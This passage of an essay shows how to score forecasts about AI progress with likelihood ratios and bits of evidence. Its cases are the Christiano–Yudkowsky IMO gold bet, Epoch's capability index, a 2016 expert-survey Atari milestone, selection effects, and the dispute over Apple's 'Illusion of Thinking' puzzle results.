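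Christiano also tried to put numbers on Yudkowsky's view. He asked why, if an unexpected idea was unlikely to beat Google's work on translation, the odds should be so different for transformative AI (TAI), "like a 50% probability for TAI but <10% for translation". Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure that this was where they disagreed. They later found one question on which they gave different odds, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

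Yudkowsky came closer to a forecast when he said that if progress is already jerky before the final stage, Christiano will be slightly more right in most weeks, but he himself will catch up with a larger success "once every year or two". If such successes arrive at random, the chance of none in five years is less than 1% if they average one a year, and about 8% if they average one every two years. Five years without one would therefore be a serious problem for this version of his view. But Yudkowsky did not commit himself to the claim that progress will be jerky before the final stage. He would also need to say beforehand what counts as a success, since he could otherwise choose any surprising result from those five years.

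### Did progress speed up, and for whom is that a problem?

Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it used data through December 2025 and reported that the best score on the index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, so the old one was about eight.

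A forecast that extended the old line from April 2024 would have been about 12 points too low by the end of the data, or about a year and a half of progress at the old rate. That is a significant error, but far less than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

A supporter of gradual progress can point out that the best score began to rise faster and kept rising, rather than jumping to a new level in one release. Christiano has never claimed that progress will continue at a constant speed. His forecast that world output will double over four years before it doubles within a single year predicts acceleration. Companies were also spending much more on AI by 2024, which is what he expects when a technology becomes valuable.

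Someone who expects sudden progress can reply that developers had found a missing piece. During 2024 they began using reinforcement learning to train language models to work through long chains of reasoning, and in September OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model of this kind. Extending the old trend line would have given no hint of this. This is also awkward for Christiano, who had said that he forecasts by looking at how well things work now and how fast they are getting better. Applied mechanically in April 2024, this method would have produced too low a forecast.

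Yudkowsky's description of a sudden change doesn't fit the data very well either. In his picture, a "gear gets added and things start to happen", perhaps slowly at first, and then progress feeds on itself. He contrasted this with turning up a dial so that everything happens 50% faster. A single change of speed followed by a steady rate looks more like the dial. Epoch's later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster rate has held but has not obviously increased further. He could answer that the slow early phase isn't over.

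The finding counts against anyone who expected the old straight line to continue. It does little to decide between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because neither had said in advance how likely he thought such a change was. Epoch also looked for the bend after it had the data, and two lines joined at the best point will always fit at least as well as one. Finally, a point on the index may not represent the same amount of ability at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

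A better test would use the size of individual steps. For example, Christiano could predict with 95% probability that no release before the end of 2028 will beat the previous best by more than 15 points, a full year's progress at the recent rate. Yudkowsky would then have to say whether he agreed. If he did, the index would not help settle their dispute, but they would at least know that before the results came in.

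### Twenty minutes of Atari

A forecast can have a date, a number and a probability and still fail to resolve because of one vague word. In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine-learning researchers when various tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. One task in the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) is very close to EfficientZero's achievement: outperforming human novices on half of Atari games after only 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge.

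One group of researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Their median answers were two years for 10%, five for 50% and ten for 90%. Another group estimated the probability for given dates, and their median for ten years was 40%. So the survey's median probability for 2026 is either 90% or 40%, depending on how AI Impacts asked the question.

Ten years later, it is still unclear whether the forecast came true. EfficientZero beat the reference human in more than half of the games (14 of 26), but only after almost two hours of play. Twenty minutes is 72,000 frames, or 18% of its limit. On the crude assumption that its scores rose in proportion to experience, its median human-normalized score after 20 minutes would be about 0.20, meaning that in half of the games it would have covered at least a fifth of the distance from random play to the reference human.

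Whether that beats a novice depends on how much the novice has practised. A person playing for the first time might well do worse, while one who had also practised for 20 minutes might do better. If "novice" means the benchmark's reference player, who had about two hours to practise, EfficientZero would clearly have failed. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, which reproduces the questionnaire, doesn't define the word. It is more specific in a related question about beating the best Go players after no more games than they had played, where it says that Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 games and AlphaGo a hundred million.

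The other terms are vague too. "Atari games" could mean the 26 games in Atari 100k, the 57 in the usual larger set or the hundreds released for the console. It was simple to exclude game-specific knowledge from a network that started with random weights, but a modern language model may have been trained on guides to Breakout. And nobody outside a laboratory can easily tell what the laboratory could do within a year if it tried.

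People who have scored the survey disagree even about a better-defined milestone, which required a system to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts this as achieved in March 2020 by Agent57, DeepMind's earlier Atari system. AI Impacts' *Atari early* judged the task more likely than not feasible, assuming respondents had meant Atari 2600 games. But Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, marked it as not achieved by February 2023.

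The totals also differ. *Forecasting AI Progress* found that two of the 2016 milestones had been met by the start of 2022, while Levermore counted ten out of 32 about a year later. Rapid progress during that year may explain some of the difference. But Levermore called his judgements somewhat subjective and gave a range of 7 to 15, and *Forecasting AI Progress* allowed that several other milestones might already be feasible.

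Levermore marked the 20-minute milestone as not achieved. He then calculated a Brier score for the survey, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The forecast he used for this milestone was 50%, so its squared difference was 0.5², or 0.25, for either outcome, and his decision about the word "novice" did not affect the experts' score.

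For the ten-year forecasts, it makes a large difference.

| Forecast for 2026 | Brier score if achieved | Brier score if not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The first group may look excellent if "novice" means someone who has never held the joystick, but it looks badly overconfident if "novice" means someone with two hours of practice and no system has since closed the gap. The experts' skill at forecasting is the same in both cases.

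The survey's organisers repeated the question in 2023 without defining the term. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains that they kept all the old tasks, whether or not they thought anyone had achieved them. The researchers who answered gave the Atari task at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. We can't tell whether they had judged that EfficientZero fell short or had simply answered a question that seemed to be about the future.

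A clearer version of the experts' forecast would name the 57 games and allow the program 72,000 frames, or 20 minutes, of practice on each. It would exclude any program that had trained on material about Atari. In at least 29 games, the program would have to beat the median score of twenty adults who had never played the game before and had also practised for 20 minutes. Collecting the human scores would take 380 hours of practice plus the time for the scored games, or about a month of full-time work for two or three people. With these terms, it would have been clear whether the forecast came true.

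## How much should one result change a belief?

Even when everyone agrees that a forecast came true, they still have to decide how far to change their opinion of the theory behind it. Bayes' theorem answers this for a pair of rival theories. We ask how probable each theory made the result and divide one probability by the other. This is the likelihood ratio, and we multiply our old odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

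Suppose a result had a 30% probability on Yudkowsky's view and 10% on Christiano's, a likelihood ratio of 3:1 in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who began at odds of 1:1 should now be at 3:1, which is a 75% probability for Yudkowsky's view if the two views are the only candidates. A reader who began at 1:9 should now be at 3:9, or 25%. Both readers changed their odds by the same factor, but the second still thinks Christiano is probably right.

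Evidence is often easier to count in bits, because we can add bits instead of multiplying ratios. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2:1, two bits are 4:1 and three bits are 8:1. A result that was equally probable under both theories provides zero bits. Moving someone from odds of 1:1 to 99:1 takes between six and seven bits. Falsification is the extreme case in which the result had zero probability under the theory, so no amount of earlier confidence can save it. Christiano's view never makes a jump impossible, so a jump can only provide a finite number of bits of evidence against it.

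### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky clearly differed in their odds on only one question they found, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day, and roughly the top 8% win gold. In February 2022, Christiano put the probability at 8% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

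| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16% | 8% | 2:1 for Yudkowsky | 1 |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 1.10:1 for Christiano | 0.13 |

Christiano compared this to gambling with credibility. Suppose he and Yudkowsky each have 1,000 points and bet at 12%, the average of their forecasts. Under a rule known as Kelly betting, each stakes the share of his points that would make them grow fastest in the long run if his own forecast were right. Yudkowsky then risks about 45 points to win 333. If there is a gold, he ends up with 1,333 points and Christiano with 667, a ratio of 2:1. If there isn't, Christiano has about 1,045 and Yudkowsky about 955.

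Yudkowsky could gain far more than Christiano, but he was unlikely to, even by his own estimate. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, his expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If Christiano's 8% was right, his expected gain was about 0.04 bits. They would have needed at least twenty independent bets like this to expect one bit of evidence favoring one of them over the other.

How strongly a gold would count as evidence also depended on how long Christiano had thought about the question. At first he thought a gold by 2025 was out of reach, and early in the conversation he put the chance below 4%. He raised it within the same week, after looking at old problems and at the scores that had earned medals. Had he kept to 4%, a gold would have given two bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's view instead of one. The extra bit would have come from Christiano's haste, since AI hadn't changed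 that week.

### July 2025

On 19 July 2025, three days after the contest, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold (quoted in Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The model had the same time as the students and no tools or internet access, and three former medallists marked its proofs for OpenAI. Two days later Google reported a result for a version of its Gemini model, which had solved the same five problems and earned the same score (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The olympiad's own examiners marked Google's proofs, and the olympiad's president confirmed the score.

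Before the contest, Christiano explained how he would settle the bet in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had answered enough questions completely correctly to win gold. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. But the AI had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, and the company couldn't adjust the AI after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best.

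The results seem to meet these conditions, and Christiano appears to have conceded. The Manifold market was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged a success, and a commenter under Christiano's original post reports that it did, "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky, who had nothing to concede, doesn't seem to have published a verdict.

The two forecasts, however, were about slightly different events. Yudkowsky's was about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's was about an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano said he would probably have given the broader event a 10% chance. With that figure, the likelihood ratio would be 1.6:1, or about two-thirds of a bit of evidence.

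Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of these contests. He defined this as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, problem 3 counted instead. Neither exception applied in 2025, so the hardest problem was problem 6, which both models failed to solve. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof, a system built to write formal proofs, solved problem 6, but that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Problem 3 therefore counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof didn't solve it. AlphaProof had also taken days instead of hours.

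*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) treats the outcome of the bet as less than clear-cut, since Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem. That explains his thinking but doesn't change the score, because he lost on gold, for which both men had given probabilities. He was right about the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits.

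### Is 2:1 too much?

Christiano originally wrote that if he and Yudkowsky had deserved equal weight beforehand, a gold should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him. One commenter called this "far too strong", particularly since neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter would have changed the weights by a factor of about 1.05 (0.07 bits) after a gold and 1.005 (less than 0.01 bits) without one.

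Christiano largely agreed. He defended the arithmetic as a natural rule in general, but he thought the sentence was unreasonable as advice, so he moved it to a footnote. The bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas readers wanted to know whose model of AI was right. People also had other evidence about the two men, and it wasn't independent of this bet.

We can put a number on the first of these reasons. Suppose there is a 25% chance that 8% and 16% reflect a real difference between the two views, and that otherwise both views, properly worked out, imply 12%. The probability of gold is then 11% on Christiano's view (¼ × 8% + ¾ × 12%) and 13% on Yudkowsky's. The likelihood ratio falls from 2:1 (one bit) to 1.18:1 (about a quarter of a bit). The commenter's factor of 1.05 would require that chance to be about 7%. That seems rather low to me, but neither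 man had derived his figure from his theory, so one bit is clearly too much.

Christiano also said that even a sudden success would be weak evidence about whether progress is steady in crowded fields, because investment in automated theorem proving had been low. He had never worked on the subject, and it had almost no trend to extrapolate. He thought many other questions would have tested the claim about crowded fields, but he and Yudkowsky couldn't find one they disagreed about. In the comments he said, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

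He did expect a gold to change some of his beliefs. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast transition to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which is exactly one bit, and the second is slightly more than one bit. He added that he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some years and never solved the hardest problems, which is what happened.

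How the gold was won also matters. Christiano thought a traditional theorem prover might get lucky in a year with convenient problems. Instead, general-purpose language models from two of the richest companies in the world succeeded. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that a small team had done it with an idea few people believed in, and that the result surprised many of his colleagues, which sounds like Yudkowsky's picture. But Google got the same score on the same problems within days by a somewhat different method, when it should have been well behind if OpenAI had found a missing piece.

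### Saying in advance what would be informative

Christiano said how he would update his beliefs three years before the contest. Greg Burnham did something similar shortly before it, in an essay for Epoch AI (2025) that sorted the possible results by how much they would show. He warned that medals are a poor measure because the score needed for gold depends on how hard the problems are for people, and different things are hard for AI systems. For example, AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 in 2024 was a long case-by-case argument that no person would want to write. Burnham was more interested in signs of creativity.

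| Possible result in 2025 | Burnham's probability | What he thought it would show |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | Quite possibly nothing new |
| A language model solves three problems | 60% | Continued progress at writing proofs |
| AlphaProof shows real creativity | 5% | An important new ability |
| A language model shows creativity, or solves problem 3 or 6 | 5% | At least a leap in proof-writing |

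The first row shows why a spectacular result can be uninformative. If a version of AlphaProof no better than the previous year's would win gold whenever the problems suited it, gold is nearly as probable without progress as with it, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1:1. An improbable result can also be uninformative, because it may be equally improbable on both theories. But when an observer has given an outcome a probability of only 5%, a rival theory could give it a much higher one.

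Google announced a result for Gemini instead of AlphaProof, so the 70% forecast, which applied only if Google released AlphaProof's results, was never tested. But two language models solved problem 3, so an event that Burnham had given a 5% chance did happen. Three weeks later, he still argued in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the contest had taught us little.

His reason was the difficulty of the problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, had rated the difficulty of the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one at 50. Problem 3, which is normally one of the two hardest, was rated only 25. Before the contest, Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. An AI could therefore be expected to solve the five easier problems and fail the sixth whether it was no better than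 these systems or considerably better.

This is a fairly good explanation for a failed forecast. Burnham had said beforehand that people should look at the problems and ignore the medal, and the students' results support him, since more than 15% of them solved problem 3, a higher share than in any of the previous ten years. But he had also written that a solution to problem 3 would mean at least a leap in proof-writing, and on the day of OpenAI's announcement he admitted that he hadn't expected language models to get better at proofs so soon. His later essay credits the models with new reliability, because they produced five complete proofs with only one submission each. So the result gave evidence about the models' reliability but almost none about their creativity.

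Other people disagreed about whether the gold medal should change anyone's beliefs. In the forum discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), Cole Wyeth called it "not an update for anyone paying attention". Garrett Baker replied that the timing and the company still mattered, and noted that the Manifold market had stood at about 40% just before the announcement. Wyeth answered that the market had fallen from about 85% during the year. He later conceded that the medal was a small update.

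Much of the evidence had arrived before July 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a series of forecasts in which the median date for an AI to win gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Anyone who had followed these changes had already made most of the update, and would count the same evidence twice if they revised their beliefs after the gold as though it were still 2021.

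### Dull results

Suppose each new benchmark result has a 10% chance of being a jump if the gradual-progress view is right, and a 20% chance if the sudden-progress view is right. A jump then favours the sudden-progress view by 2:1. A result without a jump has a probability of 90% on the gradual view and 80% on the sudden view, so it favours gradual progress by 1.125:1. Evidence this weak is easy to overlook, but it adds up. Six results without a jump favour gradual progress by 1.125⁶, or about 2.03:1, which is enough to cancel one jump.

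On these figures, the evidence favours neither view overall if about one result in seven is a jump. If jumps are rarer than that, the evidence will come to favour gradual progress, even though the jumps are more memorable and each one favours the other view.

Dull results have to count, because a person can't reasonably expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Take Christiano's statement that a gold, which he considered 8% likely, would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The average of his possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely he thought each outcome was, has to equal 30%. If *x* is his probability after four contests without a gold,

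0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × *x* = 30%

and *x* is about 28%. He listed only the large update, but it commits him to the small one.

Christiano relied on the same principle when he and Yudkowsky returned to EfficientZero. He claimed credit for three outcomes: the modest gain, DeepMind's similar results and DeepMind's lack of interest in the benchmark. If only one of these had come true, he would have counted it against himself. That makes sense only if Yudkowsky's view gave a higher probability than his own to one or none of them coming true. Yudkowsky's view must then have given a lower probability to two or three, so Christiano should get credit if at least two come true.

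Neither man gave numbers for this, but a rough example shows how it works. Suppose Christiano's view implied a probability of 80% for each of the three, Yudkowsky's implied 50%, and the three were independent.

| How many of the three are true | Christiano's view | Yudkowsky's view | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 90% | 50% | Christiano, by 0.8 bits |
| One or none | 10% | 50% | Yudkowsky, by 2.3 bits |

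The reasoning is sound, but 0.8 bits is probably too high. Christiano made the list after he knew the answers. At the time, he was unsure what DeepMind thought of the benchmark and whether its similar results favoured his view. The three items aren't independent either, since a laboratory that doesn't care about a benchmark has less reason to publish its results. Most of the credit must therefore come from the size of the improvement, which nobody had measured.

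Yudkowsky acknowledged that the size of the gain was unknown but said that "not knowing something is not the same as expecting it to update dramatically". We have to average over the possible sizes. Suppose someone starts at 50% for each view and thinks it 70% likely that the gain was small. They would give Christiano's view 60% if they learned the gain was small and 25% if they learned it was large. Their probability for his view should then be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25%, or 49.5%, almost unchanged. Yudkowsky awarded Christiano a point, so he must have been more than 70% confident that the gain was small, or have given more weight to the evidence about DeepMind.

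### Judging over a portfolio

Yudkowsky conceded the point but argued that one episode couldn't settle much. He said jumpy progress looks slow almost all the time, just as a market with some real bargains looks efficient almost everywhere. He therefore said people should judge the idea over many results, where his rare large wins could offset Christiano's frequent small ones.

Suppose Yudkowsky's view implies a 2% chance of a big jump each week, or about one a year, and Christiano's implies 1%. A week without a jump then favors Christiano's view by 0.015 bits, and a week with a jump favors Yudkowsky's by one bit, so it takes about 68 quiet weeks, or sixteen months, to cancel one jump. Whichever view is right, the evidence from a random week would nearly always favor Christiano's.

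Christiano agreed the next day that EfficientZero was not a big update and belonged in a portfolio, though he thought it was a fair example of what he would put there. He also thought it was good for people to mention possibly relevant evidence without having to stake much on it. But a portfolio is a fair test only if someone chooses its contents before the results arrive. If Yudkowsky adds jumps as he notices them and nobody adds the weeks without jumps, he will seem to be winning whether his view or Christiano's is correct.

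### The winner's curse of exciting news

In the chemistry example at the start, an observer who follows 20 independent benchmarks, each with a 10% chance of a jump, has an 88% chance of seeing at least one jump. If the true chance is 20% each, the figure is about 99%. So when an advocate of sudden progress searches 20 results and reports one jump, we learn only that there was at least one. The likelihood ratio is 99:88, or about 1.125:1, instead of 2:1. A single result without a jump would be equally strong evidence for the other side.

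The evidence changes again if the advocate reports the whole count.

| Jumps among 20 results | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5:1 for gradual progress | 3.4 |
| 1 | 4.7:1 for gradual progress | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.1:1 for gradual progress | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1:1 for sudden progress | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.4:1 for sudden progress | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.5:1 for sudden progress | 2.5 |

If exactly one of the twenty papers reports a jump, people who hear only about that paper may take it as 2:1 evidence for sudden progress, when the full record is nearly 5:1 evidence against it. This can happen without anyone lying, because people tend to share the surprising paper and ignore the other nineteen.

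Selection also exaggerates the jumps that people do hear about. Economists call a version of this the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. Yudkowsky partly blamed the "winner's curse of exciting news" for his mistake about EfficientZero. Suppose twenty papers each describe a true twofold improvement, but errors make each paper's estimate equally likely to be half the true value, correct or double. The largest estimate will almost certainly be fourfold, so a reader who sees only that paper will think progress is twice as fast as it is.

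The remedy is to expect an exciting result to turn out smaller than first reported, but this principle doesn't specify by how much. Yudkowsky may have corrected too far when he fell back on Gwern's fourfold estimate, since MuZero's published results are consistent with anything from roughly fivefold to sixtyfold.

Companies can also create a selection effect by announcing only their successes. Burnham suspected that Google would publish AlphaProof's results only if they were impressive, and couldn't work out how to allow for this in his forecast. After the 2025 contest, the mathematician Terence Tao compared selective reporting to a team leader withdrawing a team without telling anyone when none of the students has a good solution. He declined to comment on any AI result whose developers hadn't disclosed their method beforehand. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of a lucky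 gold and announced only successes, the public would have a 41% chance of hearing about at least one.

The olympiad bet also has a selection problem. Yudkowsky had proposed several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his, including a world economy that doubles within four years before the world ends, but few of these could be settled soon. They ended up betting on the question where Yudkowsky disagreed most with Christiano's first reaction. Christiano later called this adverse selection, because an opponent who can choose among someone's opinions is likely to choose one of the worst. He added that this wasn't the main reason he was losing, since AI had improved at mathematics faster than he had thought about 90% likely. Still, a fairer comparison of the two men would use questions that somebody else had chosen, with a probability from each of them for every question.

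## Do failures refute theories in the same way as successes?

Two language models reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 olympiad problems, which refuted the claim that no language model could. If both had failed, that would not have shown that language models can't win gold, because a different model, or the same model with a better prompt, might still have succeeded.

The claim "systems of this kind cannot do X" covers every such system and every way of using it, so one valid success refutes it. A failure shows only that a particular system, tested in a particular way, did not do X.

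Failures can refute claims about reliability, though. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 5 attempts out of 25. The five successes refute the claim that it can't solve the puzzle, and the twenty failures refute the claim that it always does. People who quote only one of these numbers can make the model look much better or worse than it is.

Of the three theories of progress, the scaling hypothesis is the one critics most often attack by pointing to failures. It is hard to refute this way because a supporter can always expect a larger model to succeed where today's failed. The opposite claim, that no amount of scaling will produce some ability, is much easier to refute.

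### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple reported a failure that many people took as evidence of a deep limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers used puzzles instead of school mathematics because they could adjust a puzzle's size, and models may have seen the answers to well-known mathematics problems in training.

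One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, one of which holds a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move all the others out of the way and later move them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks take at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

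In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if the actor's own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides along a single row. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

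On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions of Claude and DeepSeek matched or beat the reasoning versions while writing less. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. Claude nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with five disks, which take 31 moves, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As they approached that point, they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure made no real difference.

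Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Some commentators were less cautious. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics took the results as conclusive evidence that the models can't really reason. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote about the results in the *Guardian* under a headline about billion-dollar AIs that fail at children's puzzles, and the *Wall Street Journal* announced in a headline that superintelligent AI wasn't taking over anytime soon.

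### Impossible crossings and very long answers

Within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The Apple group had used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, which cannot get six or more pairs across. A perfect reasoner and a poor one would both fail these puzzles, so the likelihood ratio is 1:1 and the failure provides no evidence.

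Lawsen's other main objection was about the length of the answers. A model needs about ten tokens to write each move in the Tower of Hanoi, and the Apple group had limited Claude and DeepSeek to 64,000 tokens for their working and answer combined.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
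| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 disks or more, even a model with a perfect method for solving the puzzle can't write out the whole answer. Lawsen therefore asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for proper statistics. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, and a model that can reproduce the procedure as code may still be unable to carry out a thousand steps of it correctly.

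The length objection doesn't explain why the models failed with eight disks, where the list of moves takes up only 4% of the limit. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, but suggested that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much room they have. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

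In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers of more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs. They also reported that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 out of 1,023 with ten. This answers Lawsen's suggestion well, because a model that stops early to save space leaves an unfinished list, not an illegal move in the middle of one.

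They also checked whether randomness caused the failures. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to make an unlucky choice. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the towers of eight disks with the usual randomness, and none when it always chose the most probable token.

Critics had also suspected that supplying the procedure didn't help because the models already knew it. The Apple group therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no improvement. This result is less convincing because the supplied procedure tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to do a lot of searching.

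### Repeating the tests

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on both disputed puzzles, with ten trials for each size. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They usually made only legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

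In River Crossing, Gemini did far better than the Apple group's results would suggest. Puzzles with a two-seat boat are solvable only with three pairs or fewer, and Gemini solved these easily, whereas the Apple group's models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards. With a four-seat boat, Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, which is always safe because nobody is separated from their agent. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where no such simple routine works. Puzzle size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and a graph of accuracy against size can be misleading.

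Raju and Netrapalli (2026) later offered an explanation for the collapse in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk tower. They labelled the disks in random order so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and supplied a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. To find the disk for move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is third from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disk. Following the rule required no insight, but the models' accuracy still collapsed as *c* increased.

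Raju and Netrapalli think the cause is small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model decides which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The errors accumulate over a long answer until they are large enough to make the model write a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a rate of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

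accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

The middle column below uses this formula with *r* = 0.0001. The last column instead assumes that every move has the same independent chance of error, set so that the two columns agree at 100 moves.

| Moves requested | Accuracy if errors accumulate | Accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

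If errors accumulate, accuracy stays high for a while and then falls steeply, which can look like a sudden loss of the ability to reason. Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula fitted the results of eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts well, and failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model was switching between methods, and the formula fitted once they made the model use only one.

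They take this as evidence that the models' reasoning doesn't collapse. But the formula doesn't explain Apple's finding that Claude often made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. If mistakes came only from noise building up over the answer, the number of disks shouldn't matter so much. Raju and Netrapalli always used ten disks, so their experiment doesn't address this. The dispute is also partly about what counts as a failure of reasoning. A person who slips at move 150 hasn't lost the ability to reason, but that distinction may not matter to someone who needs a thousand correct moves in a row.

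In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described a way around it. The system divides a 20-disk tower puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves, asks a language model for each move several times, and accepts an answer once it leads the others by enough votes. Without this checking, a model could make only about one error in every 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of finishing. The result refutes the claim that no system built from language models can carry out such a long procedure, but not the claim that a single model working alone can't.

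The collapse in accuracy at about eight disks has survived the criticism, at least for 2025 models working without tools, but the impossible crossings and the longest towers are not evidence about reasoning. The broader conclusion about fundamental barriers has less support, because unreliable execution would explain the results equally well. Nobody seems to have published a test of the leading 2026 models on the same puzzles, so we don't know whether or where their accuracy collapses.

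### o3 and the line in the sand

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a claim that a success could refute. In 2019 he introduced a benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that he intended the benchmark as a kind of IQ test for machines, designed to resist memorisation.

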